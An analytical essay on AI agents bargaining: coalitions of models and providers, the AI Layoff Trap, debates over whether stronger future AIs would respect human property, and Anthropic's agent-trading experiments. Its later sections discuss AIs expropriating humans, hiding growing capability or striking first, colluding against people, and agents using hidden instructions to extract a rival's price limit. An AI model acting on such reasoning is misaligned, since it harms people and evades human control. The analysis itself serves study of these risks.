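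Today's cheap model can't join a coalition, so its provider would have to make the deal. The provider may well sell the stronger model too, in which case the two AIs already bargain as one party. The clerks then get $30 if they and the weaker AI are complements, and nothing if they are substitutes. This is what they would get if the stronger AI had replaced the weaker one, so common ownership can hurt them even before any replacement.

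Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lead to the same result. If the owner of the stronger AI can also run the weaker one, the clerks have no separate provider to join forces with.

A future AI with interests of its own could choose which side to take. It would have reason to bargain alongside the clerks if they could do its work, but to support replacing them if its work depended on theirs.

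**Copies of one model** have the most to gain by bargaining together, because they are nearly perfect substitutes. If a buyer needs only one of nine copies and each copy bargains alone, the buyer gets $54 of the $60 and the copies share $6. With 99 copies, they share 60 cents. If the copies bargained as a single seller, they would get $30.

The Shapley value gives the separate copies more here than they would earn if they could undercut each other. Undercutting would push their pay down to their running costs, so uniting would help them even more. When one company controls a model, its copies are already a coalition, but the company keeps the gain. Future copies that kept their own pay would have the same reason to unite. They would also have to stop anyone from starting new copies outside the union, because a single outside copy could do the job.

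Human workers are less interchangeable, but they face a similar choice. In Jacobo's model, workers can bargain individually or collectively, and a worker who bargains individually competes with others whom the firm could hire after a delay. Jacobo suggests that non-compete clauses strengthen the firm's position in individual talks and that higher minimum wages weaken it.

**Rival providers** whose models can do the same job would gain by merging or by refusing to sell separately. An exclusive contract could be enough, since the gain comes from withholding the second model. Competition law generally allows workers to form unions but restricts such agreements between companies, so the groups with the strongest reason to unite may be unable to do so.

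A provider might instead depend on another company, such as one that holds the records its model needs to detect fraud. If the insurer needs both, each company does better by negotiating alone, and each would gain if the insurer found a free substitute for the other.

But the $60 example assumes that the parties always reach a deal. If two essential suppliers each announced a price of $40, the insurer would buy from neither and nobody would earn anything. A merged supplier would avoid this mistake. Suppliers of complements may therefore have good reasons to merge even if merging weakens their bargaining position.

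### A coalition of employers against layoffs

Employers might also want to form a coalition to limit their own automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms whose workers are also their customers. In the March 2026 version, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving on her wage, but all the firms share the sales lost when she spends less.

With the paper's illustrative values scaled to a wage of $100 a day, AI can do a worker's job for $30, so replacing her saves $70. She recovers 30% of her lost income through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that replaced her bears only $5 of this loss, and its rivals together bear $30.

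The cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from $0 for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost reaches $65, which is the $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales, so it replaces 65% of its workers. If the firms decided together, they would subtract the full $35 of sales lost across all of them and replace only 35%.

A firm does best at 65% whatever its rivals do. Even if it knows that mass layoffs will hurt its sales, it would lose by holding back alone. If lost sales exceeded the saving on wages and every job were equally easy to automate, the firms could end up replacing all their workers and making less profit than if none had used AI.

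A single firm has no gap, because it bears the whole loss in sales, but the model leaves out the higher prices a monopoly might charge. Better AI widens the gap, because if an AI produces more than the person it replaces, each firm also automates to win customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all the firms do it.

A coalition of M firms takes into account M × $5 of the lost sales, so its members replace (70 − 5M)% of their workers. The profits below are per original job and relative to no automation at any firm.

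| Firms in the coalition | Share of workers replaced by members | Share replaced by outsiders | Members' extra daily profit | Outsiders' extra daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | – | $1.63 |
| Four | 50% | 65% | $2.75 | $4.63 |
| Six | 40% | 65% | $4.75 | $9.13 |
| All seven | 35% | – | $6.13 | – |

Workers also benefit. Their average income per original job, including what displaced workers recover, rises from $54.50 a day without a coalition to $75.50 when all seven firms join.

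Even a partial coalition makes every firm better off, but it helps outsiders most. They benefit when members limit their automation, and they still automate as much as they like. A firm that leaves the coalition of seven raises its profit from $6.13 to $9.13, even after the other six respond by automating more. Each firm would therefore rather let the others form the coalition, unlike in the $60 example, where the coalition kept what it won from the stronger AI.

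If firms could bind each other to an agreement, a coalition of two would be stable, because either firm would lose by ending it. But it would reduce average automation only from 65% to about 64%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms could enforce such an agreement, because they can't easily observe how much their rivals automate. Automation is also hard to reverse, so punishing a firm afterwards wouldn't undo the damage.

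The paper considers whether workers could impose the limit instead, with an AI agent bargaining for each of them. If these agents win severance pay of $20 for each day of lost work, automation becomes less profitable and displaced workers have more to spend. The gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly then shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 21. A gap remains because most of the lost sales hit rival firms, which take no part in the negotiation.

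An industry-wide union might do better, though the paper doesn't analyse one. It could demand the same limit from all seven firms and strike at any that broke it. But its threat to strike would weaken as the firms needed fewer workers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation. A tax of $30 per replaced worker would make each firm take into account the sales its rivals lose, so each would stop automating at 35% without any agreement. They claim that only such a tax can fully correct the problem, but acknowledge that a tax in only one country could push automation abroad.

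### Do the lost wages reduce spending?

The numbers above are based on the assumption that workers spend half their income on the products of seven firms, which is far too much for most industries. If they spent 1%, the seven firms would together lose only 70 cents in sales for each worker replaced. Each firm acting alone would replace 69.9% of its workers, and a coalition of all seven would replace 69.3%.

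Workers spend a large share of their income on the products of all firms combined, but a coalition of all those firms would need thousands of members. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. They may be right, but a coalition within one industry would have no reason to count lost sales in others.

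The trap also depends on what displaced workers do next. If they find equally well-paid work, it disappears. If their new jobs pay better, firms automate too little, because each firm's rivals get most of the extra sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, since research on past layoffs found large and lasting losses of income. But their 30% recovery rate is an illustration, not an estimate for AI.

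The wages a firm saves are also somebody else's income. When a firm replaces the last worker it finds worth replacing, $30 of her $100 wage goes to the AI's provider, $65 covers the cost of fitting AI into the job, and $5 remains as profit. The basic model assumes that none of this money is spent on the industry's products.

An extension of the model lets owners spend some of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend half, firms replace about 61% of their workers instead of 65%, while the level that is best for the firms jointly stays at 35%. The effect is small because replacing the last worker adds little profit.

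But the extension leaves out what happens to the other $95. If the provider's staff and shareholders spent half their $30 on the industry's products, the loss in sales would fall from $35 to $20. A future AI that kept its pay and spent it the same way would have the same effect, though this would help the firms more than the displaced workers. If the remaining $65 also went to engineers who spent half of it in the industry, sales would rise. The trap therefore arises only if much of the money goes to people who save it or spend it elsewhere, and spending elsewhere helps other industries.

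For the whole economy, the result also depends on policy. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) uses a model in which workers spend all their wages and owners save a larger share as they get richer. In this model, automation moves income from workers to owners. If policy doesn't respond, spending and investment fall, and the economy enters a slump even though it could produce more than before. As in the Layoff Trap, each firm ignores the sales that others lose when it automates.

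But if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same automation causes a boom. Workers get a smaller share of output but eventually consume more, because output grows enough to offset this. For example, if their share fell from 60% to 50%, their total income would rise as long as output grew by more than 20%.

The central bank may not be able to manage this alone. At first, full employment requires lower real wages, and because wages in dollars adjust slowly, prices have to rise to lower them. Later, weak consumer spending may require an interest rate below zero, which the model's central bank can't set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. They don't predict a slump or call it the most likely outcome.

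Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) appeared shortly before the Layoff Trap and is more optimistic. It argues that people can keep spending from their wealth after losing their jobs, and that others would invest the extra money the Federal Reserve creates. The first argument hardly applies to workers without savings. The second is stronger, because investment can replace consumer spending as a source of demand, at least while investors expect someone to buy what they produce.

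This expectation could fail if the people who receive the income don't want to buy much more. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how automation could shift income from workers who would spend it to owners who already have enough, however cheap goods become. Demand could then collapse and shrink the economy. But if monetary and fiscal policy kept total spending up, a coalition of firms would have a much smaller shortfall in demand to correct.

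According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, Tsoukalas has warned against reading the paper as a prediction that AI will crash the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the sign to look for is falling profits at the same time as mass layoffs. They say displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale, and US payroll data up to June 2026 also show no widespread job losses.

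## Would stronger agents respect the property of weaker ones they no longer need?

The analysis so far has assumed that an agent that refuses a deal keeps what it already owns. That is a fairly safe assumption today, because AI agents own nothing and a court can make the firms that run them pay for anything the agents take. It might not hold for future AIs with goals and money of their own. If these AIs no longer needed human work, people would have to live on their own land, shares and savings, and the AIs would need some other reason not to take them.

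### Trading, ignoring or taking

Suppose a person owns land that is worth $40 to her and $100 to a stronger AI. The AI can ignore the land and gain nothing. It can buy the land for $60 and gain $40. Or it can take the land and gain $100 minus the cost of the conflict, which includes any damage, punishment by others and trade the AI loses afterwards.

Suppose fighting the landowner for her land would cost the AI $20, and robbing her would also end a working relationship worth $50 to it. Taking the land then costs $70 and gains only $30, so the AI buys it. If the AI stops needing her work, taking the land costs only $20 and gains $80. She might still avoid a fight by selling, but the AI would pay at most $20 for land worth $40 to her.

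The AI compares the price with what it would lose in a conflict. The person's work protected her only by increasing that loss. The debate about property is mostly about whether anything else would keep the loss high once people have no useful work to offer.

### The argument from law

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has little work to offer, so she should care more that the locals obey the law and respect her property than that they share her values. Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time if robots used the same law with people as they used among themselves.

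Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, gave two reasons why robots would find it hard to keep the law for themselves and drop people from it. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. First, robots with most of the group's power would have to abandon that commitment at about the same time, and anyone who began organising them would risk punishment. Second, a successful raid on people would make another raid easier to organise, so many of the raiders would have to worry about becoming the next target.

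Neither reason depends on robots being kind. But Grace noted that both become weaker if an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. The raiders can then guess who will join them without conspiring, and they can treat the raid as a special case that won't be repeated against anyone on their own side of the line.

### Peace through repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to ask which legal rights for AIs would make people safer. They treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Under current law, a company can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's, so a capable AI with such goals has reason to resist.

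| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | Each gets 1,000 | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

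A law against deleting AIs might help a little. Humans could then exploit the AIs but not destroy them, and in one version the AIs get 1,500 by obeying while humans get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by rebelling, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The arrangement is fragile, though. If the combined payoff from a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't keep 3,000 and still give the AIs the 1,000 needed to stop them from rebelling.

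Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. In their game, each small trade between humans and AIs gives both sides a payoff of 3. A court makes cheating unprofitable, and the two sides can keep trading unless one attacks, which ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have got by winning a war.

The result does not guarantee peace, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium in the final game. If the AIs expect humans to attack, they get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. Contracts make peace the best outcome for both sides, but each side has reason to choose it only if it expects the other to do the same.

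The calculation also gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the discount is large enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. To exceed 5,000, the loss per trade has to be below 0.06%. With one trade a day, this means valuing a dollar next year at more than about 80 cents today, which is plausible. With one trade a week, it means valuing that dollar at more than about 97 cents, which many people and firms wouldn't accept.

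There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies were all human, and none had become useless to the others.

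Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. Selling land and other resources would preserve the peace only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on human work staying valuable. Like Noah Smith, they think comparative advantage could keep it valuable if chips are the limit on AI. If energy is the limit, AIs would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

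### Why weaker AIs might protect people

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI developers (Mechanize), tries to explain why AIs would respect people's property even if human work were worthless. He compares humanity with Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear for their own property, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing.

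His main historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage the seizures caused. The victims also did much of the work in that economy. Taking everything from people who only collected rent and dividends would not lead them to leave fields unplanted.

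Assadi's answer depends on there being several levels of AI. In the interview, he imagines weak A AIs, medium B AIs and strong C AIs doing all the work of the economy, while humans do none. The A AIs expect better models to replace them one day, which would leave them in the same position as the humans, with savings but no useful work. If the AIs have already agreed that they may rob those who are no longer useful, the A AIs can expect to be robbed too, so they have reason to defend human property now.

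Suppose the A AIs' share of the stolen property would be $10 billion, and they expect to have $60 billion in savings when they become obsolete. They should refuse to take part if robbing humans would raise the chance of losing those savings by more than one in six. (These numbers are invented too, and they ignore how far away obsolescence is. The longer the A AIs expect to stay useful, the less their future savings should weigh against money they could have now.)

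For this to work, AIs have to own something and care about keeping it. Assadi thinks this makes sense only for future models whose goals persist from one situation to the next, not for current ones. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggests that companies might stop building AIs if the AIs could keep their wages. Assadi replies that companies could train AIs to hand over their pay willingly, or the law could let companies keep a share. Filan points out that a company able to train such an AI could probably also train it not to rob people, and then the property rights would hardly matter. Assadi agrees that this would be true if training always worked that well, but he expects the values of later AIs to drift.

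AI progress also has to continue after human work becomes worthless. Otherwise the A AIs would have no successors to fear.

Stronger agents would have reason to respect weaker ones' property only if there were many AIs, none of them strong enough to win alone. An AI that could defeat everyone else and then do all the work itself would have no use for anybody's property rights. Such an AI could emerge if AI improved its own software in a rapid feedback loop. Assadi gives this feedback loop only a 5% to 10% chance because chips and fresh data would still be limited, but he says his evidence on how quickly research effort produces results is very noisy. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, mostly because of this scenario, and thinks it may be twice as high if they don't.

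Finally, AIs must be imperfect at coordinating. If they could all act as one, they could rob humans and reliably agree to stop there.

### Can useful agents exclude only the useless?

Filan objects that the A AIs can see an important difference between themselves and humans, since they produce something and humans don't. A rule that protects only those who work would keep the A AIs safe and let them share in what the AIs took from people.

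Assadi replies that the A AIs won't be useful forever, so this rule would eventually be turned against them. This answer would fail if AIs could be upgraded, because an A AI that could keep improving would never become obsolete and would have no reason to identify with people who had become obsolete. Assadi raises this possibility and asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. They might be, but AIs are probably much easier to upgrade, because engineers can design them for it, as Filan points out.

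Some AIs might also be the best that anyone could ever build. If everyone knew that the Z AIs would be the last generation, they would have no successors to fear. The Y AIs would then expect to lose their savings whatever example they set, so they wouldn't gain by protecting anyone either. The same reasoning applies to the generation before them, and so on back to the A AIs. The argument therefore works only if AIs are unsure whether progress will ever end, just as Salib and Goldstein's repeated trade can't have a known last round. Assadi thinks that an end to progress is far away and that even the best possible AI could lose its place if tastes changed.

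He also gives an answer that doesn't depend on obsolescence. Suppose the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do nothing. If the best AIs rob humans, the weaker ones may fear that they are next and go on strike, or at least demand higher pay. Filan replies that the best AIs could then take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Conquering Alaska wouldn't have given the other states this option. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centres, and that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the best AIs would have to build them again.

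The threat of a strike seems to be the better answer, because the weaker AIs can strike while they are still useful. But it protects humans only if the weaker AIs see the robbery as a threat to themselves. If the best AIs depend on small models for cheap work, the small models may see little risk to themselves and keep working.

### The line between AIs and humans

An obvious way for AIs to limit a raid would be to rob all humans and no AIs. Grace's two reasons would then offer humans little protection, because every AI would know which side it was on and which side the others were likely to take.

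Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that he sees no reason why the division between AIs and humans should matter more than others. If AIs enter the economy gradually, they will work in firms alongside people, and conflicts may be between mixed groups. He expects a gradual process because AIs and humans are good at different things, so AIs won't overtake people at everything at once. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make the division dangerous. Slaves who rebelled often killed free people indiscriminately, because the law had divided everyone into slave and free.

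This seems right as advice, but it is not very reassuring about the current situation. The law already draws this line between people, who can own property, and AIs, which are property. Granting rights to AIs would blur the line, but people and AIs would still differ in their bodies, their speed and how easily they can be copied, and any AI could recognise these differences.

The treatment of animals suggests that an obvious line between groups can matter a great deal. Filan points out that people could spare pigs in the hope that stronger AIs will later spare people, but they don't. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will always know that better AIs may come. He adds that people, unlike animals, can understand an offer and keep a promise. That difference explains why nobody trades with pigs, but doesn't fully explain why fear of setting a bad example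 has so little effect. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more likely to be vegetarian than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat.

Assadi also argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything, even with a large advantage in technology. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. The clearest exception he knows of is Tasmania, where European colonists shared no legal system with the inhabitants, who had much simpler technology. The colonists killed many of them and moved the survivors to a penal colony. He expects AIs to resemble Amazon, which developed under the same laws as a man selling ice cream on the beach and doesn't rob him, even though it is far more sophisticated.

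The example is less helpful than it seems because courts and police protect the ice cream seller from Amazon, and neither he nor Amazon controls them. If AIs ran the courts, he would have to hope that they still wanted to enforce his rights.

The historical cases also concern *total* expropriation, but a group can lose a lot without losing everything. Assadi describes Thomas Jefferson's plan to teach Native Americans modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then acquire the rest in a partly forced sale. He considers the plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. Andrew Jackson later drove the Cherokees off their land altogether, which Assadi considers irrational because other tribes stopped trusting the government and fought harder. Even if he is right about Jackson, people might fare no better with rational AIs than the Cherokees would have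 under Jefferson's plan. Similarly, when a fight costs the AI only $20, the landowner is paid much less than her land is worth to her.

### AIs that can inspect each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument that AIs will respect human property because they need the rule of law among themselves. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that there will be many comparable AIs, since one might take over before the others catch up. Even if there are many, they think the AIs could respect each other's property and not ours. An AI that robs humans might not get a reputation as a thief among other AIs, just as a farmer doesn't get one for taking eggs from his hens.

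Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or jointly build a new AI that represents all their interests. They argue that humans couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. They compare a world where humans own most of the property to a city that mice own and govern on paper, where the human residents will almost certainly take over, though nobody can predict when.

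Assadi considers the same possibilities and is more sceptical. Even perfectly rational agents fail to reach deals when they have private information or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. He notes that neural networks are opaque even to the AIs that run on them, so sharing them wouldn't prove much. If several AIs built a new one to enforce their agreement, one might hide a back door in it, and the less sophisticated ones might not be able to check for it. He expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly.

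That may be enough to stop AIs from acting as one, but the egg example doesn't require them to. If honest and dishonest farmers all take eggs, then taking eggs is no evidence of whether a farmer is honest. Robbing humans would likewise damage an AI's reputation only if other AIs expected trustworthy AIs not to do it. That expectation could sustain itself, because each AI would have a reputational reason not to rob humans. But AIs could also go on regarding the robbery as no different from collecting eggs, since none would then lose its reputation by taking part.

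Assadi's case for giving AIs property early is best understood as an attempt to establish the first expectation while people can still influence it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that AIs would all prefer the second expectation and could switch to it together. Assadi's argument requires the switch to be difficult. How difficult it would be depends on how well AIs can coordinate, which nobody can yet measure for AIs of this kind.

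### When "we could be next" works

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) tests the fear of being next more precisely, using a model of power struggles in a group whose members have different amounts of power. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can remove the others permanently. Those who remain can then do the same to each other, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Each member wants above all to survive, and then to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

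Suppose four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11. The three weaker agents have 12 between them, so they can remove the strongest.

None of the three agents is then removed. The agents with power 4 and 5 could together remove the agent with power 3, but the agent with 4 refuses because the agent with 5 would then have more than half of the remaining power and could remove it too. The agent with 3 refuses to join either of the others for the same reason.

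None of the three weaker agents wants to side with the agent with power 10 either. That agent has more than half the power in any group that includes only one or two of them, so it would remove its allies next.

If the agent with power 5 grows to 8, the coalition of the three weaker agents collapses. Agent 8 now has more power than agents 3 and 4 combined, so they can't safely join it against agent 10. Agent 3 instead joins agents 8 and 10 in removing agent 4. These three hold together because none has more than half of their combined power of 21.

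The last two rows of the table apply the same rule to humans and three AIs.

| Power of each agent | Who is removed | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 10 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 4 | 3, 8, 10 |
| 3, 4, 8 | 3 and 4 | 8 |
| Humans 0.1, AIs 3, 4, 5 | Humans | AIs 3, 4, 5 |
| Humans 2, AIs 3, 4, 8 | AI 8 | Humans 2, AIs 3, 4 |

The fear of being next can protect weak agents, but only if their removal would change the balance among those who remain. Humans with a power of 0.1 don't affect whether the three AIs can remain a stable group, so the AIs can safely remove them. This is Filan's objection with power in place of usefulness. Humans with a power of 2 are still the weakest group, but the two weaker AIs need their help against the strongest AI, which would otherwise remove both weaker AIs.

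"Power" here could mean control over courts, weapons or electricity, or the ability to sabotage a data centre, even without the ability to do useful work. Assadi mentions in the interview that weak groups often use insurgency to inflict losses on conquerors, but his argument doesn't depend on this. The model gives some reason to put more weight on it, since people who had no work but kept some control over these things could still be valuable allies for the weaker AIs.

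The model leaves out several things that could help people. Removing someone uses up no resources, nobody produces anything, and a past removal doesn't make the next one easier unless it changes who has a majority. Assadi claims that a raid makes everyone expect more raids, even if the balance of power stays the same. The model neither supports nor refutes this claim, because its agents consider only who could defeat whom.

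### When the strongest can take from anyone

Majorities don't matter if each agent can take what it wants from anyone weaker. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models this case with agents ranked by strength, where a stronger agent can take a weaker one's goods without losing any resources. The strongest therefore takes whatever it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on.

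Weaker agents may still keep something, because each agent can use only a limited amount. If there are ten plots of land and the strongest agent can use six and the second three, the weakest keeps one. If the strongest learns to use all ten, the other two get nothing. The strongest doesn't need permission or allies in this world, so the second agent can't prevent this by defending the weakest one's plot, and the risk of being next gives no agent a reason to act differently.

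The outcome can even be efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. An efficient economy might therefore leave people with nothing, so even if AIs would want one, they might not respect people's property.

If AIs can take what they want by force, people survive by being ignored, so it matters whether AIs would ever have enough resources. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so it could always use another power station to keep searching. An AI whose goals required only limited resources might leave people most of what they have.

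The jungle resembles a world with one dominant AI, or a few that never challenge each other, while the coalition model fits a world with many AIs of comparable power. Assadi largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what would happen in the first world. They disagree about how likely that world is, and about whether AIs in the second world would form a coalition that excluded people.

### Why promises fail when power is shifting

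If fighting would harm both sides, they should be able to find a deal they both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) explained that they may fail to reach one even if they know each other's strength, because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Robert Powell (2006) developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem*.

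Suppose some property yields $100 a year for two years. A fight permanently destroys a fifth of it, and the winner gets the rest. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a fight this year, but next year the AIs would be certain to win. If humans attack now, they can expect 0.8 × $160 = $128, and the AIs $32. Peace would leave $200 to share, so both could be better off. For example, humans could get $140 and the AIs $60.

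But the AIs can't make that offer credible. They can give humans at most $100 this year, so they would have to promise another $40 for next year. By then, the AIs could take everything at a cost of $20, so they wouldn't give up more than $20 to avoid a fight. Humans can therefore expect at most $120 from peace, so they attack.

In this example, the side that will later be weaker starts the war. AIs that expected such an attack would have reason to hide how capable they were becoming, or to attack first.

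Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. In the example, trade would prevent the war if it gave humans more than $8 of extra income this year. But the problem remains even with trade, so the gains from trade would have to outweigh it, which becomes harder as human work loses value. Salib and Goldstein seem to recognise the danger elsewhere, since they oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, partly because a sudden gain in power could make humans' promises to AIs less credible.

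The speed of the change matters too. If humans still had a 60% chance of winning next year, they could expect at least 0.6 × $80 = $48 that year even if they had to fight for it. Peace could then bring them at least $148 over the two years, and they would have no reason to attack now. This supports Assadi's view that people would be safer if AIs gained power gradually.

In his argument, the A AIs defend human property because they expect stronger AIs to replace them, so progress has to continue. But progress also shifts power towards the newest AIs, which can't credibly promise to respect the savings of the old ones. The A AIs have little reason to worry about obsolescence if progress is too slow, but if it is too fast, they may do better by attacking their successors early or by taking what they can from humans before someone else does.

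## What happens when AI agents of unequal capability bargain?

The AIs in that debate are hypothetical, but people have already had AI agents of unequal capability bargain over bicycles, books and supply contracts. The stronger agent usually got the better terms. In a market for second-hand goods, its advantage was worth about an eighth of the average price. In other experiments, the split depended less on capability than on which company had made the model, or on how patient the agent was told to be. Any gains and losses belonged to the agents' principals, who in many of the experiments were imaginary.

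### A market where some people had a weaker agent

For a week in December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent then got $100 to spend. The agents advertised, made offers and closed deals on Slack without going back to the employees for approval.

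Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same people and belongings. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees later brought in and exchanged the goods from only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Chance decided who got the weaker agent in the mixed markets, so differences between the two groups there should come mostly from the model.

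| What Anthropic compared | Difference when the agent was Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person, mixed markets | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Price of items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher |
| Price as a seller, all four markets | $2.68 higher |
| Price as a buyer, all four markets | $2.45 lower |

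The average price was $20.05, so having Haiku as an agent cost sellers about 13% of the price and buyers about 12%. The gap in the number of deals is also large, because the average person in the real market took part in only five or six.

The same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when an Opus agent was the seller and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60, and several buyers bid against each other and raised the price. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down.

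Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic attributes to the buyer's model. Haiku buyers may do especially badly against Opus sellers, or the two kinds of buyer may have bought different things.

A higher price only moves money from one employee to another, so these gaps don't measure how much the weaker agents reduced the total gains from trade. Haiku's missing deals might be lost opportunities, but an Opus agent might also have bought a bicycle that would otherwise have gone to a Haiku agent.

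### Why the losers didn't notice

The employees rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also showed the employees what they would have bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's. If the model had made no difference to their preferences, a split at least this uneven would have happened about a third of the time.

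So people couldn't reliably tell which agent had served them better even with the results side by side, and a real customer would see only one result. Anthropic worries that people with worse agents might lose out without realising it.

A less alarming explanation is that the difference in price was small compared with how much people cared about which things they got. Someone who wants a snowboard would rather overpay for it by $2.45 than get a bargain on ping-pong balls. But a 12% loss on everything a person haggles over in a year would be a lot of money, and it would be no easier to notice in any single deal.

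The participants were volunteers trading with their colleagues, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. Companies dealing with strangers' agents would have more reason to exploit those agents' weaknesses, for example by hiding instructions in a message that get an agent to reveal its price limit.

### Better model or tougher instructions?

Some employees asked their agents to be nice, and others told them to start with very low offers. These instructions made little difference. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the sale price. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less either.

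Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested this more systematically, with books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

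*AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, describes 201 participants, half of whom had agents instructed to be ruthless. The other half had agents that were also supposed to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved the result six times as much, or by about 0.12.

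According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), these scores are based on Claude's own ranking of the books, so they measure how well an agent did by its own estimate of what its principal wanted, which was often wrong. The employees had separately ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If those pairs are typical, then of 100 swaps that an agent considers improvements, 61 please its principal and 39 disappoint her, and an agent that bargains better makes more swaps of both kinds.

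Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their principals. A longer chat with their agents might therefore have helped people more than ruthlessness did, although upgrading the agent and chatting with it for longer could also complement each other.

A much larger experiment points to a greater role for instructions. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, and her colleagues held a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. Prompt strategy was a central driver of the results. Realtid adds that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones, and that one agent tried to trick another into revealing private information.

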